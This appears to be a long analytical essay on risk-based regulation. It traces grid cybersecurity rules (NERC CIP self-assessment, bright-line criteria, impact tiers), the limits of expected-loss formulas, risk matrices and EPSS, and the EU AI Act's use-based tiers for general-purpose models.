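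Companies may have found nothing because finding something was expensive, but there are other explanations. Assante began by noting that most of the smaller companies on NERC's register did not own anything that deserved the highest priority. The low overall figure was therefore partly by design. Some plant owners may also not have finished the work, since they did not have to comply until December 2009 and audits had not begun.

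Assante was more worried about the figures for plants and transmission lines, and suspected a mistake in method. Some companies seemed to have assumed that no asset was critical and then listed only those they could prove were. Assante suggested listing every asset and then removing those the company could show were not critical. Engineers used to "N minus 1" would also have thought about the loss of one device, when they needed to think about an intruder taking control of many, though either mistake could be made honestly.

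Many companies may not have known how to do the assessment. *FERC Proposes to Remove Risk-Based Assessment Methodologies from Reliability Standards* (Gish, 2011), a lawyer's note on the later reform, points out that many could not see how power flowed through their region and so could not tell whether their own plant mattered. FERC had foreseen this and told NERC to arrange technical help, though NERC had resisted acting as a consultant to companies whose compliance it would have to judge.

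NERC published guidance in 2009 and 2010, but FERC officials saw no significant improvement in later filings, according to *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of Power Grid Cyber Security* (2011), an audit by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General. Officials at both FERC and NERC believed that companies were under-reporting. Ignorance of the procedure is therefore a less convincing explanation, since the lists should have grown after the guidance if confusion had been the main problem. However, written guidance could not give a small company a view of the regional grid, and the audit did not establish anyone's motives.

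Counts of facilities are more informative than counts of companies, and NERC collected some when it proposed replacing the companies' methods with fixed criteria. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) reports that companies had classed 270 substations rated at 500 kilovolts or more as critical, and that the new criteria would raise this to 437. The number of critical control centres would rise from 425 to 553. These gaps don't measure under-reporting exactly, because the criteria counted every 500-kilovolt substation as critical by definition. The criteria would also cover fewer facilities in some categories, including smaller generating units, which is evidence against the view that the companies were only trying to keep their lists short. The best evidence against the methods is that NERC reviewed them at many companies of different sizes and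 concluded that they generally failed to identify all critical assets.

The evidence supports the view that the arrangement worked badly, but not that greed was the cause. Companies judged their own importance without the information to do it well, no outsider had to approve their judgment, and a company with an empty list was exempt from nearly all the other requirements. A similar question arises for AI developers who assess their own models.

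### Fixed criteria, and then tiers

In April 2012 FERC approved 17 bright-line criteria to replace the companies' own methods. For example, a power plant was critical if its units could together produce at least 1,500 megawatts, and a transmission facility was critical if it operated at 500 kilovolts or above. NERC had based the 1,500-megawatt threshold on the largest reserves that grid operators keep ready for a sudden loss of supply. It calculated that the threshold would cover about 146 generators, with 29 per cent of US capacity. Generating capacity served as a proxy for importance, much as the amount of computation used to train a model later did in AI legislation.

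Two utilities objected, according to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012). Hydro-Québec complained that the criteria relied on voltages and megawatts without assessing whether an asset mattered, and wanted to keep risk assessment alongside them. NV Energy said that some of its own 500-kilovolt lines were dead-end branches that the wider grid did not depend on. FERC answered that NERC had given a technical basis for its thresholds and that more of the facilities that clearly needed protection would now get it. Uniform criteria also made companies easier to audit and stopped one company's weak method from endangering its neighbours. However, FERC was concerned that attackers could read fixed criteria to find out what was not protected.

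The 17 criteria never came into force. NERC had another version ready by early 2013, and that November FERC let companies go straight to it, as FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) explains. The self-chosen method stayed in place in the meantime. According to the National Law Review's *Electric Reliability Actions November 21 2013 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2013), the new deadlines were April 2016 for the more important systems and April 2017 for the rest, at least seven years after the survey that exposed the problem.

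In the new version, NERC borrowed from NIST's Risk Management Framework and sorted the grid's computer systems into high, medium and low impact. The high category included large control centres, and the medium category included plants and transmission facilities much like those the 17 criteria would have covered. Every other system that could quickly affect the grid counted as low-impact, so a company could no longer escape the rules by finding that none of its systems was critical. But NERC had set no specific controls for the low category, and FERC told it to fix that.

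The low category remains a problem because most systems are in it, and rating each one separately misses what could happen if someone attacked many of them together. FERC (2026) therefore approved new controls in March 2026 that will require companies to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public argued that detecting intruders was not enough without stricter duties to respond. FERC replied that companies were already required to have incident response plans and left any further requirements to NERC's future work.

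Regulators still relied partly on self-assessment. When FERC called for standards on physical attacks in March 2014, it again let owners assess which of their facilities were critical. This time, someone other than the owner would have to verify the assessment and could add facilities to the list or remove them.

### From security frameworks to AI

NIST applied its experience with security to AI in January 2023, when it published the AI Risk Management Framework at the request of Congress. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, which it builds on, it groups an organisation's work under headings. Organisations "govern" by assigning responsibility, "map" a system's context and possible harms, "measure" the risks, and "manage" them by deciding what to do. Likelihood is part of this method because NIST includes it in its definition of risk.

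NIST based the AI framework on the looser model it had designed for companies, rather than on its rules for federal agencies, which set compulsory impact categories and list controls for each. It acknowledged that poorly understood AI risks are hard to measure, and it left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An AI developer can therefore use the framework in good faith while choosing its own method and risk limit, much as power companies could under the first CIP-002. But no law made the AI framework compulsory, so a developer that finds no serious risk does not gain an exemption.

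The framework can still have legal effects. A 2025 Texas law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and has substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

Several groups have proposed versions for the most capable models. Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, first published a profile of the AI framework for general-purpose models in 2023. To address one gap in the framework, they advised developers to set limits on unacceptable risk in advance and to decide at set points whether to go ahead with a model. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee and colleagues (2024) considered three approaches from security, in which a developer organises its work by function (as NIST does), by stage of a model's development, or by the techniques that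 attackers use. They recommended starting with functions, mainly because NIST's framework already existed, and developing the other two for later use.

Another option is to define the attacker. In its comments to FERC on the grid, Entergy had proposed that NERC describe a standard adversary against whom every company would design its defences. Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND did something similar for AI in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The RAND team described five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. A developer can choose a level without estimating how often such attackers will try, but the levels address only theft, not the harm that a model could do without being stolen.

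## What the method assumes about likelihood and impact

Multiplying the frequency of a loss by its cost gives a useful answer only under certain conditions. Much the same conditions apply to later methods that score risks with words or grids instead of dollars. Anyone who uses these methods assumes that:

- analysts can list the harmful outcomes;
- analysts can estimate how often each outcome happens, and those frequencies stay stable;
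- losses fit on one scale;
- the average is a fair summary of the losses;
- attackers do not adapt to the defence.

Computer security is a good field for testing these assumptions because specialists have tried to measure security for more than fifty years, and some of their predictions can now be checked against public records of attacks.

### Listing the losses and pricing them

Analysts can list the general kinds of harm. Intruders and accidents disclose, modify or destroy data, or make a computer unavailable, much as they did when Courtney drew up his scheme.

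Listing the ways in which these harms could happen is much harder. Security teams work from a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. It held more than 318,000 flaws by June 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. In October, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that were public but missing from the catalogue. Attackers also find flaws that nobody else knows about and exploit them before a patch exists. Google's researchers caught 90 of these "zero-days" in 2025, according to ProjectDiscovery's *The Vulnerability Curve Bent with the AI Curve*. The victims could not have listed those flaws beforehand. Jansen (2009), in *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, a review for NIST, adds that a system usually looks less secure some years after an assessment, because successful attacks reveal routes that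 the assessors had not imagined.

Stolen money, replacement laptops and staff overtime can all be measured on one scale. Losses that fall on other people are harder to measure this way. If a company values a leak of medical records at whatever a court would make it pay, a leak that leads to no lawsuit appears to cost nothing. Jansen also notes that because organisations' goals differ so much, the same computer system, holding equally sensitive data, could be secure enough for one organisation and not for another.

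Some officials no longer try to measure different kinds of harm on a common scale. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) describes a decision tree from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for deciding which flaws to fix first. Users rate the effect on their organisation's mission separately from the effect on public well-being. If the harm to the public would be irreversible, the combined rating is high regardless of the effect on the mission. Users therefore don't have to decide how many dollars of lost output equal one injury.

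### Counting attacks

A count of attacks can be hard to interpret. If antivirus software catches more viruses this month than last month, Jansen explains, there may be more attacks. But the software may also have improved, or another defence that used to stop viruses before they reached the software may have failed.

Worldwide counts can be fairly steady. Google's researchers caught attackers using 106 zero-days in 2021, then 63, 98, 75 and 90 in the following years, and 2026 is on course for about 88. A forecaster who took the average of the first five years, 86, would have been close. The count omits an unknown number of zero-days that nobody caught.

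The number of newly disclosed flaws has been much less steady. In 2026, Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* projected about 66,000 for the year, up from 48,185 in 2025. Empirical Security has since described the year's growth as a doubling in one post and more than a tripling in another. Attacks have not grown as fast. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used gained 245 entries in 2025, and Trend Micro expected it to gain 290 to 300 in 2026. An analyst who assumed that attackers use a constant share of new flaws would therefore have predicted far too many attacks.

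These totals give little information about any one organisation. A hospital that wants to estimate how often someone will break into its own network may have had only one serious break-in, or none, on which to base the estimate.

### Two risks with the same average

Suppose a retailer suffers 300 frauds a year, costing $1,000 each. A second company faces only one kind of loss, which costs $300 million and happens on average once in a thousand years. Both have an annual loss expectancy of $300,000.

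If the frauds are independent, the retailer's yearly total will fall between about $265,000 and $335,000 in nineteen years out of twenty, so it can budget $300,000 for fraud as a running cost. The second company will almost certainly lose nothing this year, but it may one day lose everything. If it saved $300,000 a year, it would need a thousand years to cover the loss. Soo Hoo considered ALE's failure to distinguish these two cases its main drawback, because an organisation may be able to tolerate frequent small losses even if a rare large one would be catastrophic.

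The retailer, unlike the other company, can also check its estimate within months. Thirty years without the disaster would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only frequencies above about once in ten years. At that frequency the ALE would be $30 million, a hundred times the original estimate, and the thirty-year record would be consistent with both figures.

The average is a fair summary when losses are numerous, largely independent and small compared with the wealth of whoever bears them. A large government might reasonably use averages for laptop thefts across its departments. When a loss could close an organisation, its managers also need to know how large the loss could be and whether the organisation could survive it.

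### An attacker with two doors

FIPS 65 warned that a measure against one threat might make another more frequent. A second invented example shows how much that can matter. An attacker tries to rob a building once a year, and a successful robbery costs the owner $1 million. The building has two doors. Attempts on the first succeed 50 per cent of the time and attempts on the second 40 per cent, so the attacker always chooses the first. The owner's expected loss is $500,000 a year.

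A better lock would cut the chance of success at the first door to 10 per cent, and the expected loss there from $500,000 to $100,000. But the attacker can switch to the second door, where the expected loss is $400,000, so the lock saves only $100,000. An owner who overlooks the switch and pays $200,000 a year for the lock will expect to gain $200,000 a year, but will lose $100,000.

The owner could not have found the problem in past records, because nobody had ever tried the second door. The value of each lock also depends on whether the other is installed. An identical lock on the second door alone would be worth nothing, because the attacker never goes there, but it would save another $300,000 once the first door is secure.

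Accidents do not adapt to defences, so engineers can estimate the risk that a dam or power supply will fail without considering what an opponent knows. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that probabilistic risk assessment, a standard engineering method, is unsuitable in general for terrorism because attackers can use what they know about the defender. In one of their examples, attackers know how the defender's experts have ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. If they avoid the two likeliest because the defender is prepared for those, and the two least likely because those are hard to carry out, they will choose the middle one, and the ranking will be wrong because the experts published it. If the attackers instead trust the experts and attempt whichever attack is ranked first, a random ranking would be just as accurate.

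How much this matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends the same message to a million addresses may not notice that one company has improved its filters, but a spy who wants that company's designs will look for another way in.

### Formulas and coloured grids

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials had to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect. Several of their methods multiplied three numbers: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget. The formula also leaves out correlations between the three numbers.

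The formula can understate the risk, even if every number in it is correct, when attacks are more likely at times of high vulnerability. Suppose a warehouse is well guarded on half the nights of the year, when a burglary succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and badly guarded on the other half, when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Its average vulnerability is 50 per cent, so with one attempt a year and $1 million at stake, the formula gives a risk of $500,000. But a burglar who watches the building will come on a badly guarded night, when the risk is $900,000.

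Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, proposed that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the defenders best off after that response. The owner of the two doors would have found the true value of the lock this way. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants and can do, which is often the hardest part.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying. This is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each box is coloured to show its priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10 per cent. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's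 example of two fuel leaks that the well-known matrix in *MIL-STD-882C*, a US military standard, ranks in the wrong order.

In a simple grid, for example, a probability might count as high above 50 per cent and a loss as high above $50 million. A risk is then low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
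| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| C | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

A has the largest expected loss but gets the lowest rating. Comparing A with B and A with C by coin toss would be right half the time, while the grid gets both comparisons wrong. Cox calls matrices potentially "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is common in security. That verdict depends on expected loss being the right measure. If a $60 million loss would bankrupt a company, it could have good reason to worry about C first, but the grid gives C the same rating as B, which the company could survive.

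### Deep uncertainty and missing data

Some of these problems would shrink with better records. Others come from deep uncertainty, where the probabilities or even the possible outcomes are unknown.

A hospital that buys a new model of disk drive does not know how often the drives will fail, but it can wait or ask other hospitals, and its estimate will improve because the drives will keep failing for much the same physical reasons. How often a foreign intelligence service will try to enter the hospital's network depends on international politics, which patients the hospital treats and how well other targets are defended. All of these can change before anyone has observed enough attempts to calculate a rate. More data about past attempts would help only if these conditions stayed similar.

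RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty somewhat more widely, to include cases in which experts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. Under that definition, people can face deep uncertainty even with plenty of data if they can't agree on what they want.

People who use the term "deep uncertainty" often trace it to the economist Frank Knight, but Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, argues that Knight meant subjective probability and expected scientists to find ways of quantifying it. Cooke thinks people frequently invoke deep uncertainty to prevent quantification. This is a fair warning for security, because a company that calls every attack unpredictable has an excuse for not counting the ones it could count. But a panel of experts can always be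 persuaded to name a probability, and their willingness to do so is weak evidence that they know it.

Defenders can sometimes choose well without settling on one probability. Brown and Cox imagine terrorists who can attack one of two targets, such as port cities. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success in city A and a 60 per cent chance in city B. A successful attack on either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared. The government can prepare one city thoroughly, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both cities partly, cutting the deaths in either to 200,000.

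On these figures B looks like the obvious target, so the standard analysis favours preparing B. The terrorists may do some research first, however, and find out whether a particular attack would work. The government may not know how much they can find out. Brown and Cox's probabilities imply the following expected deaths:

| What the terrorists can find out first | Prepare only B | Prepare both partly |
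|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing only B leads to 60,000 fewer expected deaths than preparing both cities if the terrorists learn nothing useful, but more in the other two cases. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, in this example preparing both cities. *Confronting Deep Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (Cox, 2012) reviews this and other methods for cases where nobody knows the correct probability model, including plans that people revise as they learn. Such methods reduce the need for probabilities but do not remove it. In the example, the government still has to accept the figures of 30 and 60 per cent, and it has to have thought of both cities.

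### Parker's case against measuring risk

In 2007 Donn Parker, an American who had studied computer crime since the 1970s, argued that security risk management as a whole was a mistake. He called it "the emperor's new clothes" and blamed it for the poor state of security.

Parker began by distinguishing business risk from security risk. A business chooses to invest money for profit and can measure the result. A security risk depends on enemies whose skills, motives, resources and location are unknown, and who may attack at any time through flaws the defender doesn't know about. Blocked enemies try elsewhere, so reducing one risk may raise or lower others in ways nobody can trace. The size of an attack also doesn't predict the size of the loss. Parker's example was Barings, a London bank that collapsed because one branch, in Singapore, had not assigned certain duties to different people.

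Parker also doubted that data would ever settle the matter, because victims keep their losses secret. Companies also keep their risk assessments secret, so the security literature contained no proof that assessments worked. Talk of risk also made it easy for managers to refuse to fix a security weakness, since they accept risks every day in exchange for other benefits and could treat the weakness as one more risk.

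Parker wanted organisations to show diligence instead. They would compare themselves with others in similar circumstances, do better than them, meet or exceed legal requirements and recognised standards, and adopt good new controls as these appeared. An outsider can check most of this without estimating probabilities.

The argument is strongest against precise figures for rare, deliberate attacks, and Parker limited it accordingly. He accepted that managers could justify measures against continuing losses, such as virus attacks, by calculating the return on investment, because those losses were certain to happen. He therefore thought that the retailer's frauds could be measured but the thousand-year disaster could not.

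Diligence has difficulties too. An organisation that cannot afford every recognised control has to choose among them, and it is hard to explain why backups should come before stronger door locks without some view about which losses are more likely or worse. Copying similar organisations also fails if they are all making the same mistake. American courts have defined negligence in terms of risk. Soo Hoo cites a 1947 case about a barge, in which Judge Learned Hand held that a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. A company that wants to avoid negligence under that test has to do the multiplication that Parker rejected, though it may well be able to point to common practice when it has no figures.

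In *Does Risk Management Make Sense?* (Schneier on Security, 2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that good data are often missing and that the risks keep changing. But every security decision involves weighing benefits against drawbacks, so he thought people would manage risk anyway. Their only choice was whether to use the available data or rely on "emotions, hunches and anecdotes".

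### Calculating with doubtful numbers

Soo Hoo had already proposed decision analysis, which business schools had taught since the 1960s, as a way to calculate risk without pretending to know more than one does. The analyst lists the available choices, the uncertain facts and the value of each possible result, and gives each uncertain fact a range of values with probabilities. The analyst starts with a simple model, finds out which uncertainties could change the decision, and gathers more information only about those.

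The diverted cheques in FIPS 65 show the difference. The team there could not tell whether the fraud would cost about $33,000 a year or $333,000, and a control that prevented it would cost $100,000. If the team thinks the two figures equally likely, the average is about $183,000, so the control is worth buying. If the team could find out the true figure first, it would buy the control only if that figure was $333,000, and its expected cost would fall from $100,000 to about $67,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $33,000 to find out, perhaps by surveying how many employees know about the loophole. FIPS 65 had told teams to pick one figure and carry on, so they would have calculated neither the average loss nor the value of learning more.

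The even odds are still a guess, and Soo Hoo's case study shows how much that matters. It applied the model to publicly available data and found that only the cheapest extra safeguards were worth buying, and that organisations may have been right to spend little on security. But Soo Hoo called this conclusion "very weak", because the data were anecdotal and, according to many security experts, understated computer crime.

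Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a 2005 method by Jack Jones, breaks the estimate into parts. An analyst estimates how often attackers come into contact with a system, how likely they are to act once in contact, and how their abilities compare with the difficulty of getting in. Together these give the frequency of losses. The analyst separately estimates the cost of those losses, such as lost production, incident response, replacement, fines and damage to reputation.

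For instance, criminals might send a company 400 false invoices a year. If its staff pay one in 200, it will have two losses a year, which at $30,000 each total $60,000. Two analysts who disagree about the total can see whether they disagree about the number of false invoices or the share that staff pay. The company can count the invoices, and can test its staff by sending false ones itself. It has no comparable way to find out how likely a foreign spy is to act. FAIR includes that probability in the calculation but does not supply it.

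Soo Hoo expected insurers to supply many of the missing numbers. A company that makes a claim has to tell its insurer what happened and how much it lost, so claims would produce the loss records that companies otherwise keep to themselves. Insurers would turn those records into actuarial tables, as Browne had hoped at the 1972 workshop. Soo Hoo thought this was inevitable.

Insurance does help with losses that are rare for each company but common across many. If a thousand companies each face the $300 million loss once in a thousand years, an insurer covering them all will see about one a year. It can then estimate the frequency within a decade or two, and each company can pay a yearly premium instead of risking the full loss. But the losses have to be largely independent. If all thousand companies use the same faulty software, one attacker could cause hundreds of claims in a week. In June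 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world within hours. An insurer could have learned little about the frequency of such an event from twenty years of ordinary claims. Claims also include only the losses that policies cover, which may leave out much of the harm to customers and the public. Laws that require companies to report data breaches provide other records, but these usually count the people affected and seldom give the full cost.

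### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The most successful measurement, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), addresses a narrower question. It gives each catalogued software flaw a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. Its model learns from past attacks, using evidence such as the flaw's age, the company that makes the software, online discussion and whether attack code is publicly available.

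Most security teams had relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks Exploit Prediction Scoring System EPSS*, a page from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, notes the CVSS publisher's warning that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk". A rating that leaves out likelihood creates an enormous amount of work for a team with thousands of flaws to fix.

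*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compares the two scores. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 50.7 per cent of all scored flaws. It would cover 74.6 per cent of the flaws that attackers used in the following month, but attackers would use only about 6 per cent of the flaws it fixed. A team using EPSS could cover about the same share by fixing 6 per cent of all flaws, and attackers would use 47 per cent of those. Empirical Security reports that version 5, released in June 2026, outperformed version 4 on the same data, scoring 0.633 against 0.514 on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing about 0.025.

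Jacobs helped to create EPSS, and Empirical Security runs it and sells related services, so independent tests are useful. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) imagined a team that, 30 days after new flaws are published, has time to examine only 5 per cent of them. They ranked the flaws by each score on day 30 and checked which ones CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the next 180 days.

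| Flaws published | New flaws | Later in CISA's catalogue | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

A random choice of 5 per cent would have found about two of the 40 flaws from 2025, so EPSS did eight times as well as chance. Its lead over CVSS that year did not depend on how ties were broken. So many flaws shared a CVSS score of 9.8 that the team would have needed another rule to choose among them, but even the luckiest choice would have found only nine of the 40. The 2026 result is much less informative because it rests on only 11 flaws, and CVSS could have found anywhere from one to five of them depending on how ties were broken.

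In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither top 5 per cent. The test was hard because it left out flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30, and a flaw can be under attack without ever entering the catalogue. Still, a team that fixed only the flaws EPSS ranked highest would have missed most of those that CISA later listed.

Koscinski and colleagues judged EPSS more harshly, concluding that it rarely predicted exploitation because fewer than 20 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever scored above 50 per cent before CISA listed them. That conclusion seems too strong. If a hundred flaws each have a 10 per cent chance of attack, attackers should use about ten of them, and a model that scored all hundred at 10 per cent would have been right. Still, the finding shows that a team shouldn't wait for a score above 50 per cent before acting. Scores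 can also rise quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw that EPSS rated at 3.5 per cent a week after publication and at 63.8 per cent by day 30, about seven weeks before CISA listed it.

EPSS works as well as it does partly because its designers avoided the hardest assumptions. They have a list of flaws, thousands of attacks a month to learn from, and a forecast they can check 30 days later. They can revise the scores every day as attackers' habits change. Attackers could read the public scores and choose other flaws, as the terrorists do in Brown and Cox's example, but the results so far suggest that most of them don't, or that the daily revisions keep up with those who do.

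The designers achieved this by leaving out much of what ALE was meant to include. An EPSS score of 90 per cent means that someone will probably attack the flaw somewhere in the world. It does not measure how likely a particular hospital is to be the target, how likely the attack is to get past the hospital's other defences, or how much harm it would do. EPSS also cannot score a flaw that nobody has reported.

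### Which security risks have proved measurable

Organisations can measure losses that are frequent, limited in size and similar from year to year, such as those from power failures, routine fraud and common malware. Parker and Soo Hoo disagreed on other points, but both accepted that losses from common malware can be measured. Analysts can also predict, well enough to save a great deal of work, which known flaws attackers will use somewhere in the world. Insurers can in principle measure rarer losses if many companies face them independently.

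Nobody has shown a comparable record for a determined attacker's choice of target, for attacks on a particular organisation through unknown flaws, or for a single event that damages thousands of organisations at once. Experts can give numerical estimates for all three, which may help them find where they disagree or compare defences. But no one can check these estimates soon enough to correct them, and estimating which target an attacker will choose may change the attacker's choice.

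Severity alone is no better a guide. An organisation can often describe the worst that could happen to its data, which is why FIPS 199 starts there, but harm to other people is much harder to estimate than the cost of repairs. Jansen concluded in 2009 that the major attempts to measure the security of whole systems had each had "only limited success". EPSS has improved on that record for one component of risk, but it has not produced the reliable dollar estimate that Courtney wanted of what an organisation stands to lose.

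## Sorting AI by use, and why general-purpose models do not fit

The EU's AI Act sorts the uses of AI into tiers, and a company works out its duties mainly from what its system is for. Nobody has to calculate how likely a system is to cause harm to find out which rules apply to it, so the Act avoids many of the measurement problems that troubled computer security. But sorting by use is an awkward way to regulate a model that people can put to almost any use.

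### Four tiers from product-safety law

The Act has four levels of duty:

- It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- It allows high-risk systems onto the market only if they meet detailed requirements.
- It attaches transparency duties to some systems. Users of a chatbot must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, for example, and systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output as artificial.
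- It leaves everything else, such as spam filters, almost unregulated.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is by being a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. The second is by having a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must manage its risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security.

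The procedure comes from product-safety law. A lift manufacturer has to show that its lifts meet the legal requirements before selling them, usually by following published technical standards. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. The AI Act applies this procedure to software, but with fewer outside checks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, notes that among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, currently involve notified bodies. The maker of a tool for screening job applicants, for example, assesses the tool's compliance itself.

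According to Ebers, EU legislators borrowed from product law because the EU has no general power to harmonise its members' human-rights law but can remove barriers to trade between them. They therefore fitted the protection of fundamental rights into a law about products.

Product law also relies on a product's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is a separate concept. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a high-risk system stays in that tier even if a person makes the final decision, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider can avoid the tier by documenting that its system does only a minor task in a listed area, such as finding duplicate applications, and poses no significant risk.

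The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. Legislators postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The dates now in force are:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
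| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that is on the market before the requirements for it take effect does not have to comply until its provider significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a screening tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting those requirements, as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

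### One model, two services

The argument that such tiers cannot work for general-purpose models is short:

1. An AI system's tier depends on its intended purpose.
2. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.
3. Therefore no tier fits a general-purpose model.

Suppose a developer trains one language model and rents it to two companies. One uses it to suggest dinners based on what people have in the fridge. The other sells software that uses it to rank job applicants.

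The tiers handle these two services well. The recipe service has transparency duties and little else, while the ranking software is high-risk because Annex III lists employment. Both services use the same model, but the law treats them differently because an unfair rejection matters more than a bad recipe.

Tiers mostly depend on purpose, but the 2026 amendments created an exception. Under the text that the European Union published in July, a provider may not sell an image generator intended for making sexual images of real people without their consent. It also may not sell one that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A general-purpose image generator can therefore fall under the ban because of what it can do, regardless of its stated purpose. Legislators can write such rules for general-purpose systems when they can name the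 harmful output.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose, but each of the two services built on it does. Sorting by use becomes difficult again when the developer sells the model directly to the public as an assistant for any task. Under the European Commission's draft, such an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show someone sorting CVs. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

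Most developers will presumably exclude hiring from the permitted uses. If an employer then uses the assistant to rank applicants, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and access for testing, but the amended Act releases it from that duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could therefore be responsible for a system it did not build and cannot examine. The company that sells ranking software is better placed, because the Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to providing the information and help the company needs.

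Two identical assistants can therefore fall into different tiers because their developers describe them differently. This has some justification, since an employer decides to use an assistant to screen job applicants and can check who gets rejected, while the developer may not know about this use.

No tier fits the model, but this matters only for some harms. Unfair hiring happens through a particular use, which the law can regulate. But if the model can give expert help with growing a dangerous virus, a user might get that help by typing the right question into the recipe service, which has almost no duties under the Act and no staff who know about viruses. The ranking company is no better placed to prevent this. Of the three, only the developer could have found the ability or removed it, so rules for uses leave a gap here.

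### Ebers's complaint

Ebers thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, but that the Act doesn't truly follow it. Legislators did not explain how they chose the uses in Annex III, and they had little evidence. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation. Negotiators later added more uses with little or no justification.

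Ebers also objects to using a list to decide which systems are high-risk. A list covers harmless tools in the listed areas, and providers then have to prove that these tools qualify for an exemption. It also leaves out risky systems in other areas, such as a robot that keeps an elderly person company but does not count as a medical device. Unlike EU law on medical devices, the Act also has no separate step for weighing risks against benefits. Medical device law could allow a diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can follow if its greater accuracy outweighed that drawback, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act would.

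The criticism that the EU's list of high-risk AI uses lacks supporting evidence is more convincing than the criticism that the list is fixed in advance. The US list of high-risk foods is also fixed in advance, but FDA staff scored the risks before drawing it up, and EU legislators did nothing comparable. Assessing each system separately also has difficulties, as American power companies showed when they decided for themselves which of their facilities were critical.

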